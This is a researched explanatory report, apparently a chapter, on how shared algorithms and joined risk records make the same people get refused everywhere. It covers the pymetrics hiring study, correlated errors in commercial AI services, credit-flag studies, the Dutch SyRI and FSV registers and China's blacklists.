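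Errors can overlap more for one group of people than for another, as *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows with an example of two lenders. Each lender has plenty of data on one group of borrowers and builds its own model for them. Neither has enough data on a second group, so both buy the same model from an outside company. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay. Each lender then passes a common fairness test, equal opportunity, because it wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in both groups. If the lenders' own models err independently, 1% of good borrowers in the first group are refused by both lenders, compared with 10% in the second group, where the lenders make identical mistakes.

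The nine-point gap follows from the general formula σ₁σ₂|ρ₀ − ρ₁|, where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the two lenders' decisions on good borrowers in each group, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each lender's decisions vary. In the example, σ₁σ₂ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the correlations are 1 and 0, so the gap is 0.09. The gap disappears only if the lenders' decisions are equally correlated in both groups or the lenders make no mistakes.

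Gradwohl and colleagues also tested whether correcting each lender's model separately makes lending fairer overall. They used about 890,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club and compared people with and without mortgages, since the data did not record race or sex. With 100,000 training examples, adjusting two competing models to be fair individually made the pair less fair in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the models differed. With 300 examples, this happened in more than three quarters of runs. The test used simple models and one dataset, and the harm shrank with more training data. A regulator who corrects lenders one by one may still make the market less fair without noticing.

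### Decisions in sequence

Colleges and lenders make decisions in parallel, but a reused score is often one step in a sequence. For example, a screening company's score removes some applicants, and the landlord then chooses among the rest.

In the simplest case, unfairness multiplies. If qualified people from one group pass each of two stages at 80% of the rate for qualified people from another, they get through both at 64% of that rate. But *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) showed that this calculation works only if both stages are judged against the final goal. In its hiring example, some people would do a job well but have poor CVs because nobody taught them how to write one. An employer may be fair at the interview stage to everyone with a good CV, and fair at the hiring stage to everyone it interviews, and still lose more good workers from one group than from another.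 A credit score used to filter tenants has the same weakness, and according to Mary Louis's complaint, so did SafeRent's score.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that the damage from two stages in sequence can span the whole scale. Two equally able people can end up with opposite results even though each stage is fair on its own terms. With two side-by-side deciders of the kind described above, the gap between two people can at most double.

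Decisions that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined. Suppose a firm has 100 equally able workers in ten fixed teams. It picks one team at random for a project, so everyone has the same 10% chance. After the project, it promotes the whole team if that team is team seven, and otherwise promotes nobody. The draw is fair, and the promotion stage compares only members of the chosen team and treats them all the same. But of the workers who get onto the project, only those from team seven are ever promoted, even though all are equally able.

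A realistic version is harder to spot. A firm might pair each minority worker with a more experienced majority colleague, either to mentor them or to hold them back, and then promote the better performer on each team. Every comparison within a team is fair, but minority workers are rarely promoted. Similarly, a letting agent who steered people with little credit history towards the most sought-after buildings would reduce their chances of getting a home without any landlord changing a rule.

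Checking each stage separately cannot reveal this unfairness, because it depends on whom each person is compared with. Dwork and colleagues propose that the first stage take account of the kinds of rules later stages may use, and give similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of group. This is feasible inside one firm, but much harder when the first stage is a credit bureau that does not know who will use its score or for what.

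### Measuring the overlap

To find out how far the errors of real systems coincide, researchers need a yardstick. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed one for what they call outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people to fail everywhere:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems, so the denominator is the share of people who would fail everywhere if the systems erred independently. H is 0 if nobody fails everywhere, 1 if the share who do is what independent errors would produce, and above 1 if it is larger. For the five systems at the start of this section, H is 1 when errors are independent, about 10,500 when one person in 100 has a mistake in the shared file, and 160,000 when all five systems fail the same people.

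The size of H means little without the failure rates. If two landlords each refuse half of all applicants, H cannot exceed 2, even if they refuse exactly the same people. H can also reach 10,000 when the problem affects only a third of one per cent of people.

H also depends on what counts as a failure. Bommasani and colleagues counted wrong predictions in their experiments, but the formula works for refusals too, and refusals can overlap for good reasons. Suppose 10% of applicants cannot afford a flat, two landlords both refuse all of them, and each also wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, independently. H is then almost 5, although the landlords' errors do not overlap at all. An H above 1 for refusals therefore shows that the same people are losing out, but it takes more evidence to establish whether a shared mistake is the reason. The basic formula also assumes that everyone is judged by every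 decider exactly once, which is true of few renters or borrowers.

Bommasani and colleagues used H to test whether shared data makes systems fail the same people. In one experiment, they trained three models on US census records to predict people's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same survey. Across several datasets and types of model, sharing the records generally raised H and left accuracy almost unchanged. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and for photographs of faces it made failures overlap less. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit by race alone could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

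Scores in commercial use can also depart from independence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that one vendor's software recommended rejecting the same applicants everywhere more often than would be expected if its recommendations were independent.

Models trained on the same data make overlapping errors partly because they share the data's gaps. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified people who may be missing from the training data. If the group is one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them all. If five companies each draw their own sample of 1,000, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.7%. Retraining on the same data can help with errors caused by random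 choices during training, but only more data will help with errors caused by a gap in the data.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that much of the worry about shared algorithms rests on a mistake. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers use one ranking or 90. The second-ranked person on a shared list still gets a job, because the first employer takes the top candidate and the next takes the runner-up. A shared algorithm shuts out more people only if each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed score, and then only because separate algorithms would create more places.

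The objection is sound where places are limited, but many of the scores used to judge people have fixed cut-offs. A fraud scorer's clients can accept or block any number of orders, and a platform can suspend any number of accounts. The calculation at the start of the section applies directly to these decisions. Renting is in between. A flat usually goes to somebody, so a shared tenant score mostly changes who gets it, but a landlord with a minimum score may leave the flat empty for another month if every applicant falls below it.

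## Are the same people refused everywhere?

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, provides the best evidence on this question. It studies pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened job applicants for large employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant had a single ID, so the researchers could follow one person from employer to employer, which is impossible with a single employer's records.

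### One vendor, 156 employers

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored at or below 0.5. The researchers counted these as refusals, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all.

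Twelve of the games were the same for every position. Pymetrics kept the results and reused them if the person applied to another client within 330 days, so a bank and a manufacturer could judge someone months apart on the same results. Companies usually used different models. In 42 cases, companies shared a model, which gives a person the same score each time, but very few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies.

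Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were refused at all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average refusal rate, about 3% would have been. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were refused at all ten, compared with about one person in 6,000 by the same calculation. The study's own baseline for independent decisions uses each position's actual refusal rate, and the share of people refused everywhere exceeded it at every number of applications.

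The 4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a small and unusual group. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied only once. Someone hired after a second application would normally stop applying, which alone would leave more repeatedly refused people in the group than the baseline predicts.

A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Of the 939 people with results, even the least successful was recommended by 52 models, or 11%. A sample of this size could still have missed a group of people who would fail every model, making up as much as about 0.3% of all applicants, or some 10,000 people.

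Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they listed the models that had judged other applicants to the same jobs, 145 on average, and drew positions at random from that list. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 is rough, since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, but the gap between 25 and ten does not depend on who chose to keep applying. Passing the screen only gets an application to a recruiter.

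The study also found racial gaps that did not appear in the pooled figures. US guidelines treat a selection process as suspect if it passes one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all applications, pymetrics met this standard for every racial group the researchers compared. When positions were examined separately, 10.6% failed it for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from each model, and the games included no questions about race. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so these figures cover a minority of applicants.

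### The software or the applicant?

A person who fails ten screens may be unsuited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, so they could not tell which refusals were wrong.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Some of these companies used screening software, probably from different vendors, and others did not. Their responses closely matched what would be expected if each had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may therefore come from one vendor judging everyone.

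The comparison is weaker than it appears because Kline and his colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age whose effect they wanted to measure. Ten employers therefore had little reason to reject the same invented person, whereas real applicants differ in ways that can count against them with many employers. The experiment shows that large employers can decide almost independently about similar people, but not how much of the overlap at pymetrics would disappear if each employer bought its screening elsewhere.

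*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by most of the same researchers, examined how often a user would find that no available AI product worked. It covered commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM that recognised spoken commands, judged the emotion in a face or decided whether a text was positive or negative. The study compared three competing services for each task, using their answers on 11 datasets for each year from 2020 to 2022.

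On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, they got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, so H, the measure of overlap described earlier, is almost 5.

Improvements to the services did little for the people whom every service failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service reduced its error rate on a set of Chinese restaurant reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 answers that both of its rivals also got wrong, but made 78 new mistakes where both rivals were already wrong. Across all datasets, failures shared by every service made up 27% of the mistakes that a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

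Part of the overlap comes from some cases being harder than others. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the pattern if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The models' errors overlapped on photographs that both doctors got wrong, but on those both doctors got right, the models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent.

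The two doctors' mistakes overlapped more than the models' did, although two doctors are a very small sample. Handing decisions back to people would therefore not necessarily spread refusals more evenly. The models failed together about eight percentage points more often than expected from independent errors on the darkest skin, and slightly less often than expected on the lightest. The doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

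Misheard digits rarely harm anyone, and nobody had to pass all three services to get anything. The pymetrics study went further by applying the same method to decisions about real job applicants.

### Does the overlap cost anyone a job?

Even if the same people fail every screen, the number of people without work may not rise. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of jobs applies here, and the pymetrics records provide no evidence against it, because they show who was recommended but not who was hired. At the average rate, an employer with ten vacancies and 2,404 applicants would recommend about 1,400 of them, and if its model recommended another hundred, there would still be ten jobs.

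Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study and a leading critic of shared algorithms, thinks the loss comes earlier, when an applicant rejected by every screen loses the chance to have a person consider her. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the applicant has a chance while she prepares her application, even if the software then rejects it, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began.

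That reply is less convincing for someone on her second pymetrics application. Pymetrics held game results fixed for 330 days, so for the rest of that period she could not improve hers by practising or by learning from the refusal. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the worry that a person's scores might follow her from firm to firm, but their main answer is that a good system would respond to new qualifications and effort. The games did not measure qualifications, and new effort could not change the results until the period ended. She still had some chance, because each model weighted the results differently.

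Their argument also relies on employers working down a shared list until they reach people other employers passed over. But a typical position has some 1,400 people above the cut-off, so an employer would rarely need anyone below it. A person below the cut-off keeps losing to others, even if the total number of jobless people stays the same.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that different algorithms can also leave the same person out year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B is not hired. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still second on both lists and is again not hired. Using different algorithms therefore does not guarantee that the people left out will change from year to year. The example does not show whether they change more under different algorithms or a shared one, and pymetrics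 applicants could at least play the games again after 330 days. A direct test would be to check whether people who had failed everywhere did better the second time.

In their defence, Hedden and Raghavan concede more on one point than their conclusion suggests. When they simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, the firms together hired better people if each had its own independent estimate of every candidate than if they all shared one estimate of the same quality. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but they doubt that anyone could build one cheaply. The pymetrics models did not average estimates in this way, since each learned from one client's employees.

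Hedden and Raghavan also say that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to find, and the pymetrics study partly supports this. Pymetrics held outcomes from 156 employers, which no outsider could have collected employer by employer. But the researchers found the racial gaps only because pymetrics agreed to open its records and they analyzed each position separately.

The defence is therefore strong on how many people find work but weaker on whether the same people are repeatedly refused. The paper describes its analysis as theoretical and calls for studies of markets that move towards or away from a shared algorithm.

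### Training models to err on different people

Companies that must learn from the same data might still build models that make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove when this is possible but don't test it on real data. Their measure is the probability that several models are all wrong about a given person.

The simplest way to make the models' errors independent is to train each one on its own sample, but five models then need five times as much data. A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it instead. Each model is then a little less accurate, but in the simplest setting, where some rule the models could learn would classify everyone correctly, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against failing together than one model trained on everything and used twice.

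Retraining on the same data helps only with errors that come from random choices during training. Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to limit how much a prediction depends on the data sample. If a developer fixes the random choices and trains on two different samples, the two predictions about a person differ with probability at most ρ. If q is the chance that a single model is wrong about that person, then for most samples, the chance that k models trained on the same sample are all wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

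With q at 5%, ρ at 0.25% and five models, this limit is 0.15⁵, or about 76 in a million, and it holds for at least 95% of samples. Five copies of one model would all be wrong 50,000 times in a million. But the data needed to reach a given ρ grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 160,000 here. Collecting five separate samples takes far less data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend it unless a developer needs this kind of stability for other reasons.

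Many companies now adapt the same large pre-trained model instead of training their own, which adds another shared source of error. Suppose half of all possible pre-trained models lead to a 10% error rate for a certain person and the other half to none, so her average risk is 5%. The chance that five companies all fail her is 0.3 in a million if each starts from a different pre-trained model, but 5 in a million if they all start from the same one. The chance is higher with a shared model because, if that model is a bad one for her, all five companies have the 10% error rate.

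None of these methods corrects a false entry in a person's record. The theory assumes that the models receive the right facts and learn the wrong rule from them. When Irene Walsh's file contains a debt she does not owe, a hundred models trained on separate data would all use that false entry. Similarly, each client's model at pymetrics learned from different employees but scored an applicant on the same set of games.

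### One flag in several areas of life

Each measurement so far covers only one area of life. Hiring comes closest to de facto scoring, but a person can fail every pymetrics screen and still have a flat, a bank account and car insurance. Most evidence covering several areas comes from economists who study what happens when a bad mark disappears from a credit file. Lenders, employers and landlords may all consult the file, so a change in it can affect several decisions at once.

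*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) studies a change in how long Swedish credit registries kept records of non-payment. The law required them to delete a record after three years. Until October 2003, they waited until the end of the third calendar year. After that, improved computer systems let them delete each record exactly three years after it was made. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore carried the record for three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried it for only three years. People who defaulted late in the year gained little or nothing from the change, so the researchers could use them to account for other trends in the economy.

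The people studied had borrowed from pawnshops, and many were at the margins of regular work. Those who lost the mark earlier were about three percentage points more likely to be employed that year, and they were also more likely to move to a new home. The researchers estimated that removing the mark a year sooner raised yearly wages by about $1,000, four times the increase in credit.

Employers' own checks seem to be the main reason. Banks could see how many unpaid debts a person had, but employers saw only a flag showing that there was at least one. When the flag disappeared, credit rose only for people with many debts on file, while employment rose about equally for people with many and with few. If easier borrowing had led to the jobs, employment should also have risen mainly for people with many debts. Spouses' incomes did not change either, though they might have if households had lacked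 the credit they needed to find work. The flag therefore hurt people with one old debt nearly as much in the job market as people with many.

The American results are quite different. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) compared people who had filed for two kinds of personal bankruptcy. US credit bureaus remove the flag for one kind after seven years and for the other after ten. The study followed both groups around the seven-year point, using credit files for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

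Removing the flag immediately raised credit scores by nine points, from an average of 594. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of almost half. Within a year, the share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points from 41%, but only among those whose flags disappeared between 2008 and 2011, when lenders had become stricter. Employment hardly changed. The data rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment over three years, or of more than 0.4% in earnings.

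Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference between credit and jobs to what a bankruptcy flag predicts. They studied people whose flags had just been removed, so new lenders and employers could no longer see the bankruptcy. These people were much more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than others with similar credit scores. But they were about as likely to hold the same job three years later as other workers in the same industry with similar starting pay. The flag is therefore useful to lenders but nearly useless to employers, and US employers appear to give it little weight.

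Swedish employers apparently gave the mark more weight, perhaps because it was rarer. Dobbie and colleagues cite surveys in which 0.6% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, while 20.8% of American households were late on some debt. The Swedish marks were also newer, at three to four years old rather than seven, and the people in the Swedish study had weaker ties to regular work. Both studies measure what happens when an old mark disappears, so neither shows how much a new one harms someone. Together, they suggest that one record can affect both borrowing and work, but that the extent depends on the country and on who reads the record.

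The studies also don't show whether the same people are affected in both areas, because each effect is an average for a group. In Sweden, the people who got the extra jobs may or may not be the ones who made the extra house moves. The American researchers used separate datasets for credit and employment, so they could not check whether the people who gained credit also found work. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) followed 246,000 people but looked only at credit.

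No published study appears to have counted how often the same person is refused by a bank, a landlord, an insurer and an online platform, or compared that number with what would be expected if the decisions were independent. No one has estimated what share of these refusals comes from one false record, as in Walsh's case, and what share from a real difficulty, such as a low income, that each company has good reason to consider.

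Pymetrics held every applicant's results under one ID. Nobody holds a comparable record of Walsh's refusals, because the credit bureau does not know that the platform suspended her account, and the platform does not know that landlords refused her. To count people like her, researchers would have to match refusals from all these companies to named individuals, which would create a file on each person that no company now has.

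## What happened when governments joined risk records on purpose?

The companies that refused Irene Walsh cannot see one another's files, but a government can let its agencies share theirs. The Netherlands and China have both done this to catch fraud and recover unpaid debts. One Dutch system combined records into a single score, another spread a flag that was then reused, and Chinese agencies agreed to punish people on one another's blacklists.

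### SyRI: one score from 17 kinds of data

Dutch agencies began joining records on a small scale. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared the water use of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with what officials knew about their living arrangements. From 2014 a law gave a legal basis to a larger system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"). The fullest public description of SyRI is in the judgment that stopped it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

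Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project. They could supply 17 kinds of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance status. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify for use.

A separate agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the joined files through a risk model. Each risk indicator added points, and a total above a preset cut-off made a person, company or address a potential hit. The agency restored the identities of the hits and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those cases to the bodies in the project, and to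 the police or prosecutors if they asked. The report stayed on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

An indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur, but rarity alone is weak evidence of fraud. One example was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time. If one in 200 honest people and one in 200 fraudsters fit that description, it is rare but does not help to tell them apart. The government said that it had validated its indicators and that points also depended on other things, but it did not show the public or the court how.

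The Dutch government defended SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and could only prompt an investigation. It kept the model secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to it, which meant the court could not check this description. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because outsiders could not verify how the system chose people. The government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud.

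The court also examined who had checked the combination. Each body had to decide whether its own data were necessary for the project, so the housing records and the tax records might each pass without anyone considering what they reveal together. The government argued that the separate reviews added up to an overall one. The court disagreed and objected that no independent party assessed the whole before the files were joined.

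The court did not object to joining records as such. It accepted that the state should use new technology against fraud, and cited uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. Those figures describe the extent of fraud, not the amount SyRI found. The claimants said that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. The government ran only five projects under the law and did not appeal the ruling.

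### The tax authority's fraud register

From 2013 until early 2020, staff at the Dutch tax authority entered tips, suspicions and queries about named people into the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"), and colleagues elsewhere in the authority looked them up. The FSV computed no score. The chair of the data protection authority said it listed more than a quarter of a million people, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable.

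The tax authority hired the consultancy PwC to measure the effects. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) used 480 entries to estimate what happened to the 114,978 people whom the directorate for private taxpayers had entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. About 58% were entered because screening rules had flagged their tax returns. Another 14% were entered because an outside organisation had asked the tax authority about them, which need not mean that anyone suspected them of tax fraud.

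Much of the damage came from a "fraud" box that had two meanings. The directorate ticked it for 34% of people, to show that it was investigating them. The benefits directorate could tick it for people it had found to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. More than 4,200 employees could read the register, but they couldn't tell from the tick which meaning applied.

The other mark, "1x1", covered 40% of people. Cases with this mark went to a special team in the debt collection department because fraud was possible, but some collection staff took the mark as proof of fraud. After being entered in the register, about 5,000 people asked the authority to cancel part of a tax debt or agree a debt settlement. PwC estimated that about 3,900 people with the mark were refused although nobody had found intent or gross negligence. Some refusals may have had other reasons, but PwC thought there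 were too many to be explained by chance. Around 4,800 people with the mark were also refused relief on debts from later years.

For 5,608 people, an entry in the register led to a code for intensive supervision, and that code led to another entry. PwC did not observe any direct harm from the repetition, but staff also used FSV data in risk models, where one suspicion recorded twice can look like two separate suspicions.

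The directorate removed only 345 of its 114,978 people from the register. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, found that staff who investigated a signal generally did not record the result in the FSV, so a taxpayer whose return turned out to be correct looked the same to colleagues as one still under suspicion. About 7,400 people stayed under intensive supervision after the tax authority had accepted a return without changes, although some may have been there for a new reason.

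The consequences could be harsher for people who relied on benefits. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) covers 9,084 people whom the benefits directorate, which paid allowances for rent, health insurance and children, had entered in FSV. Nearly half went onto a supervision list, for 4.8 years on average, and an official had to check each of their new applications or changes by hand. About 1,200 people turned out to be entitled to what they had received, but some 400 of them stayed on the list. In about 250 cases the directorate stopped payments the day it entered the person, without investigating first.

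Some people attracted suspicion by asking for help. Staff classed various contacts as information requests, including questions from citizens, objections, requests for a payment plan and reports of identity theft. After such a request, about 200 people ended up on the supervision list and 400 on a list that held up final decisions on their benefits.

People with a "1x1" mark could also lose access to a payment plan based on their income. About 1,000 did, though PwC could not establish that the mark was always the reason. They had to repay in at most 24 monthly instalments regardless of income, so a family that owed €12,000 would have had to pay at least €500 a month.

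### Flags that left the tax authority

PwC searched about 300,000 emails in 18 shared mailboxes to see how far information from the FSV register had spread. Its *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) reports 536 occasions on which staff passed FSV information to outsiders, covering about 12,000 people in total. Most of these people were listed in five files attached to four emails. Three of the emails went to consultancies that were probably working for the tax authority, and the fourth went to an employee's private account.

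About 90% of the exchanges were with public bodies, including municipalities, benefits agencies, the police and prosecutors. Recipients also included health insurers. In 235 cases, an outside body had formally requested information about someone, and the answer also mentioned the FSV.

A government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, confirms that the tax authority also made entries because it had received such requests. If a municipality asked about a resident's income, the tax authority might therefore enter the resident in the FSV because of that question and send a reply with "entered in FSV" in the subject line. An official who knew only that the FSV was a fraud register could take this as a second reason for suspicion.

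The count of 536 may be too high or too low. In 262 cases the FSV was mentioned in the subject line, and staff told PwC that they added such notes after dealing with a message, so some recipients may never have seen them. But PwC identified about 125 other mailboxes that it had not searched, and expected the true extent to be much larger. PwC did not establish what recipients did with the information, so nobody knows how many people lost a benefit or a service elsewhere because of an FSV entry.

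Staff could export between 20,000 and 30,000 signals at a time, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no rules limiting exports. PwC found hundreds of files containing FSV entries on the private taxpayers directorate's shared drives, so closing the register did not delete every copy of its entries.

In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice from the board of European data protection authorities, breaks this down by violation:

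| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the register | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose described in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
| Poor security | €500,000 |
| Late advice from the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
| Information kept too long | €250,000 |

The missing purpose helps to explain the rest, since purpose limitation cannot work if nobody has written down what the data are for.

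The government offered compensation to people whom the register had harmed and an apology to the others. It set the payment at €375, based on what courts award for non-material damage, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023). In June 2025 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that the minister's refusal to pay compensation is a formal decision, according to a case-law newsletter from the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak, 2025). Applicants can therefore contest a refusal before an administrative judge, but they still have to show that they qualify.

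### The childcare benefits scandal

The FSV came to public attention during a larger scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Sometimes the reason was a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

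The two affairs involved some of the same offices. A team called CAF looked for intermediaries, such as childminding agencies or tax advisers, who might be helping clients commit fraud, and then investigated the clients too. PwC estimated that the private taxpayers directorate entered about 5,800 people in the FSV because of a signal from CAF. One CAF investigation included more than 35 spreadsheets listing people's first and second nationalities, and staff used such analyses to choose whose tax returns to examine. A family could come under suspicion because of whom it had hired, or partly because of its nationality.

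In both affairs, a label also led to a financial penalty. Parents could not get a payment plan suited to their income if officials had labelled them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. People with a "1x1" mark faced much the same restriction.

But the register did not cause the scandal by itself. PwC found no mass entries from CAF among the people whom the benefits directorate had put in the FSV. It concluded that the register contributed to people's problems, but that the root cause was the directorate's unpredictable handling of suspicions. Staff followed dozens of different routes for similar cases, and about 500 of the 2,300 people who sent in evidence got no reply. The government also told the Tweede Kamer that people in the FSV and parents in the childcare scandal were not comparable.

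### China's blacklists and joint penalties

China has no single national score for its citizens. A 2014 government plan for a "social credit system" set out broad aims, and ministries, courts and cities then built many separate systems. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong province, gave residents points, and the company Ant Financial ran a private score called Sesame Credit. In 2019 the national planning agency, the NDRC, said cities could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishment.

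In China, blacklists have mattered more than scores. The best known is a list the Supreme People's Court began in 2013 of people who can comply with a court judgment but refuse to. Other agencies keep lists for serious tax offences, unpaid wages, food safety violations and much else. Each list has a narrow purpose, and the court's is easy to defend because creditors who win in court often struggle to collect.

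The penalties spread through agreements between agencies. In January 2016, 44 government and other bodies signed an agreement on people who defy court judgments, and agencies made dozens of similar agreements for other lists. Suppose a shopkeeper ignores a judgment to pay a supplier 80,000 yuan. Once the court lists him, he cannot buy a plane ticket or a seat on the fastest trains, run a state-owned company or send his child to an expensive private school. Banks may also refuse him a loan. These separate bodies don't need a score to refuse him. Because they all act on one shared list, they are reusing a flag, and their decisions are not parallel refusals in the strict sense.

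According to official figures, the system had blocked 17.46 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.47 million attempts to buy fast-train tickets by the end of 2018. One person may account for many of these attempts. According to the same official report, the pressure made about 3.5 million people and companies meet their legal obligations, but the report does not include an estimate of how many would have done so anyway.

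### Catalogues and credit repair

Local officials took the idea further than the central government wanted, and some places included jaywalking or other minor misconduct in credit records. In December 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance requiring agencies to have a basis in law or central policy for treating a record as credit information and for imposing penalties based on it. The guidance also limited blacklists for "serious" untrustworthiness to a few fields, such as threats to public health and safety, serious market abuses and refusal to carry out court or administrative decisions.

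A year later the NDRC and the central bank published two national catalogues, which they have since revised. One lists the kinds of public record that may count as credit information, and the other lists the permitted penalties. The first editions had 11 categories of record and 14 penalties. The penalties fall into three groups. The first takes away rights, for instance by banning someone from an industry, a post, luxury spending or foreign travel. The second covers administrative measures such as closer inspection and exclusion from subsidies. The third covers steps that banks and credit agencies may take on their own initiative, such as lending more cautiously. Local governments can add items only through local legislation.

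The catalogues give a person grounds to object that a city had no authority to record a misdeed or impose a penalty. They do much less to limit penalties in areas unrelated to the misdeed. The court's list can still lead to bans on travel, spending and jobs, and the third group allows for lenders using public records in their own decisions. The catalogues also give some of these cross-area penalties a firmer legal basis. The EU's ban on social scoring instead focuses on whether someone suffers in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

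NDRC rules on credit repair that took effect in May 2023 let people and companies apply to have a record taken down once they had corrected the misconduct and a minimum period had passed. A State Council plan of June 2025 sorted records into three tiers. Minor records normally stay unpublished, ordinary ones are public for up to a year, and serious ones are public for one to three years. New NDRC rules based on the plan took effect in April 2026.

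The central bank, which runs a separate register of loans, offered a one-off amnesty. It would automatically hide a late payment from lenders if the borrower had fallen behind by no more than 10,000 yuan on a loan between 2020 and 2025 and repaid in full by the end of March 2026.

The Supreme People's Court reported that new entries on its list fell by almost a quarter in 2024, and that credit repair returned about 2.8 million people and companies to normal business that year. These figures are the best evidence that the spread has narrowed, although they count people entering and leaving one list, not the penalties each listed person faces. The drop in new entries could be due as much to more patient judges as to the catalogues.

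### What joined records are good for

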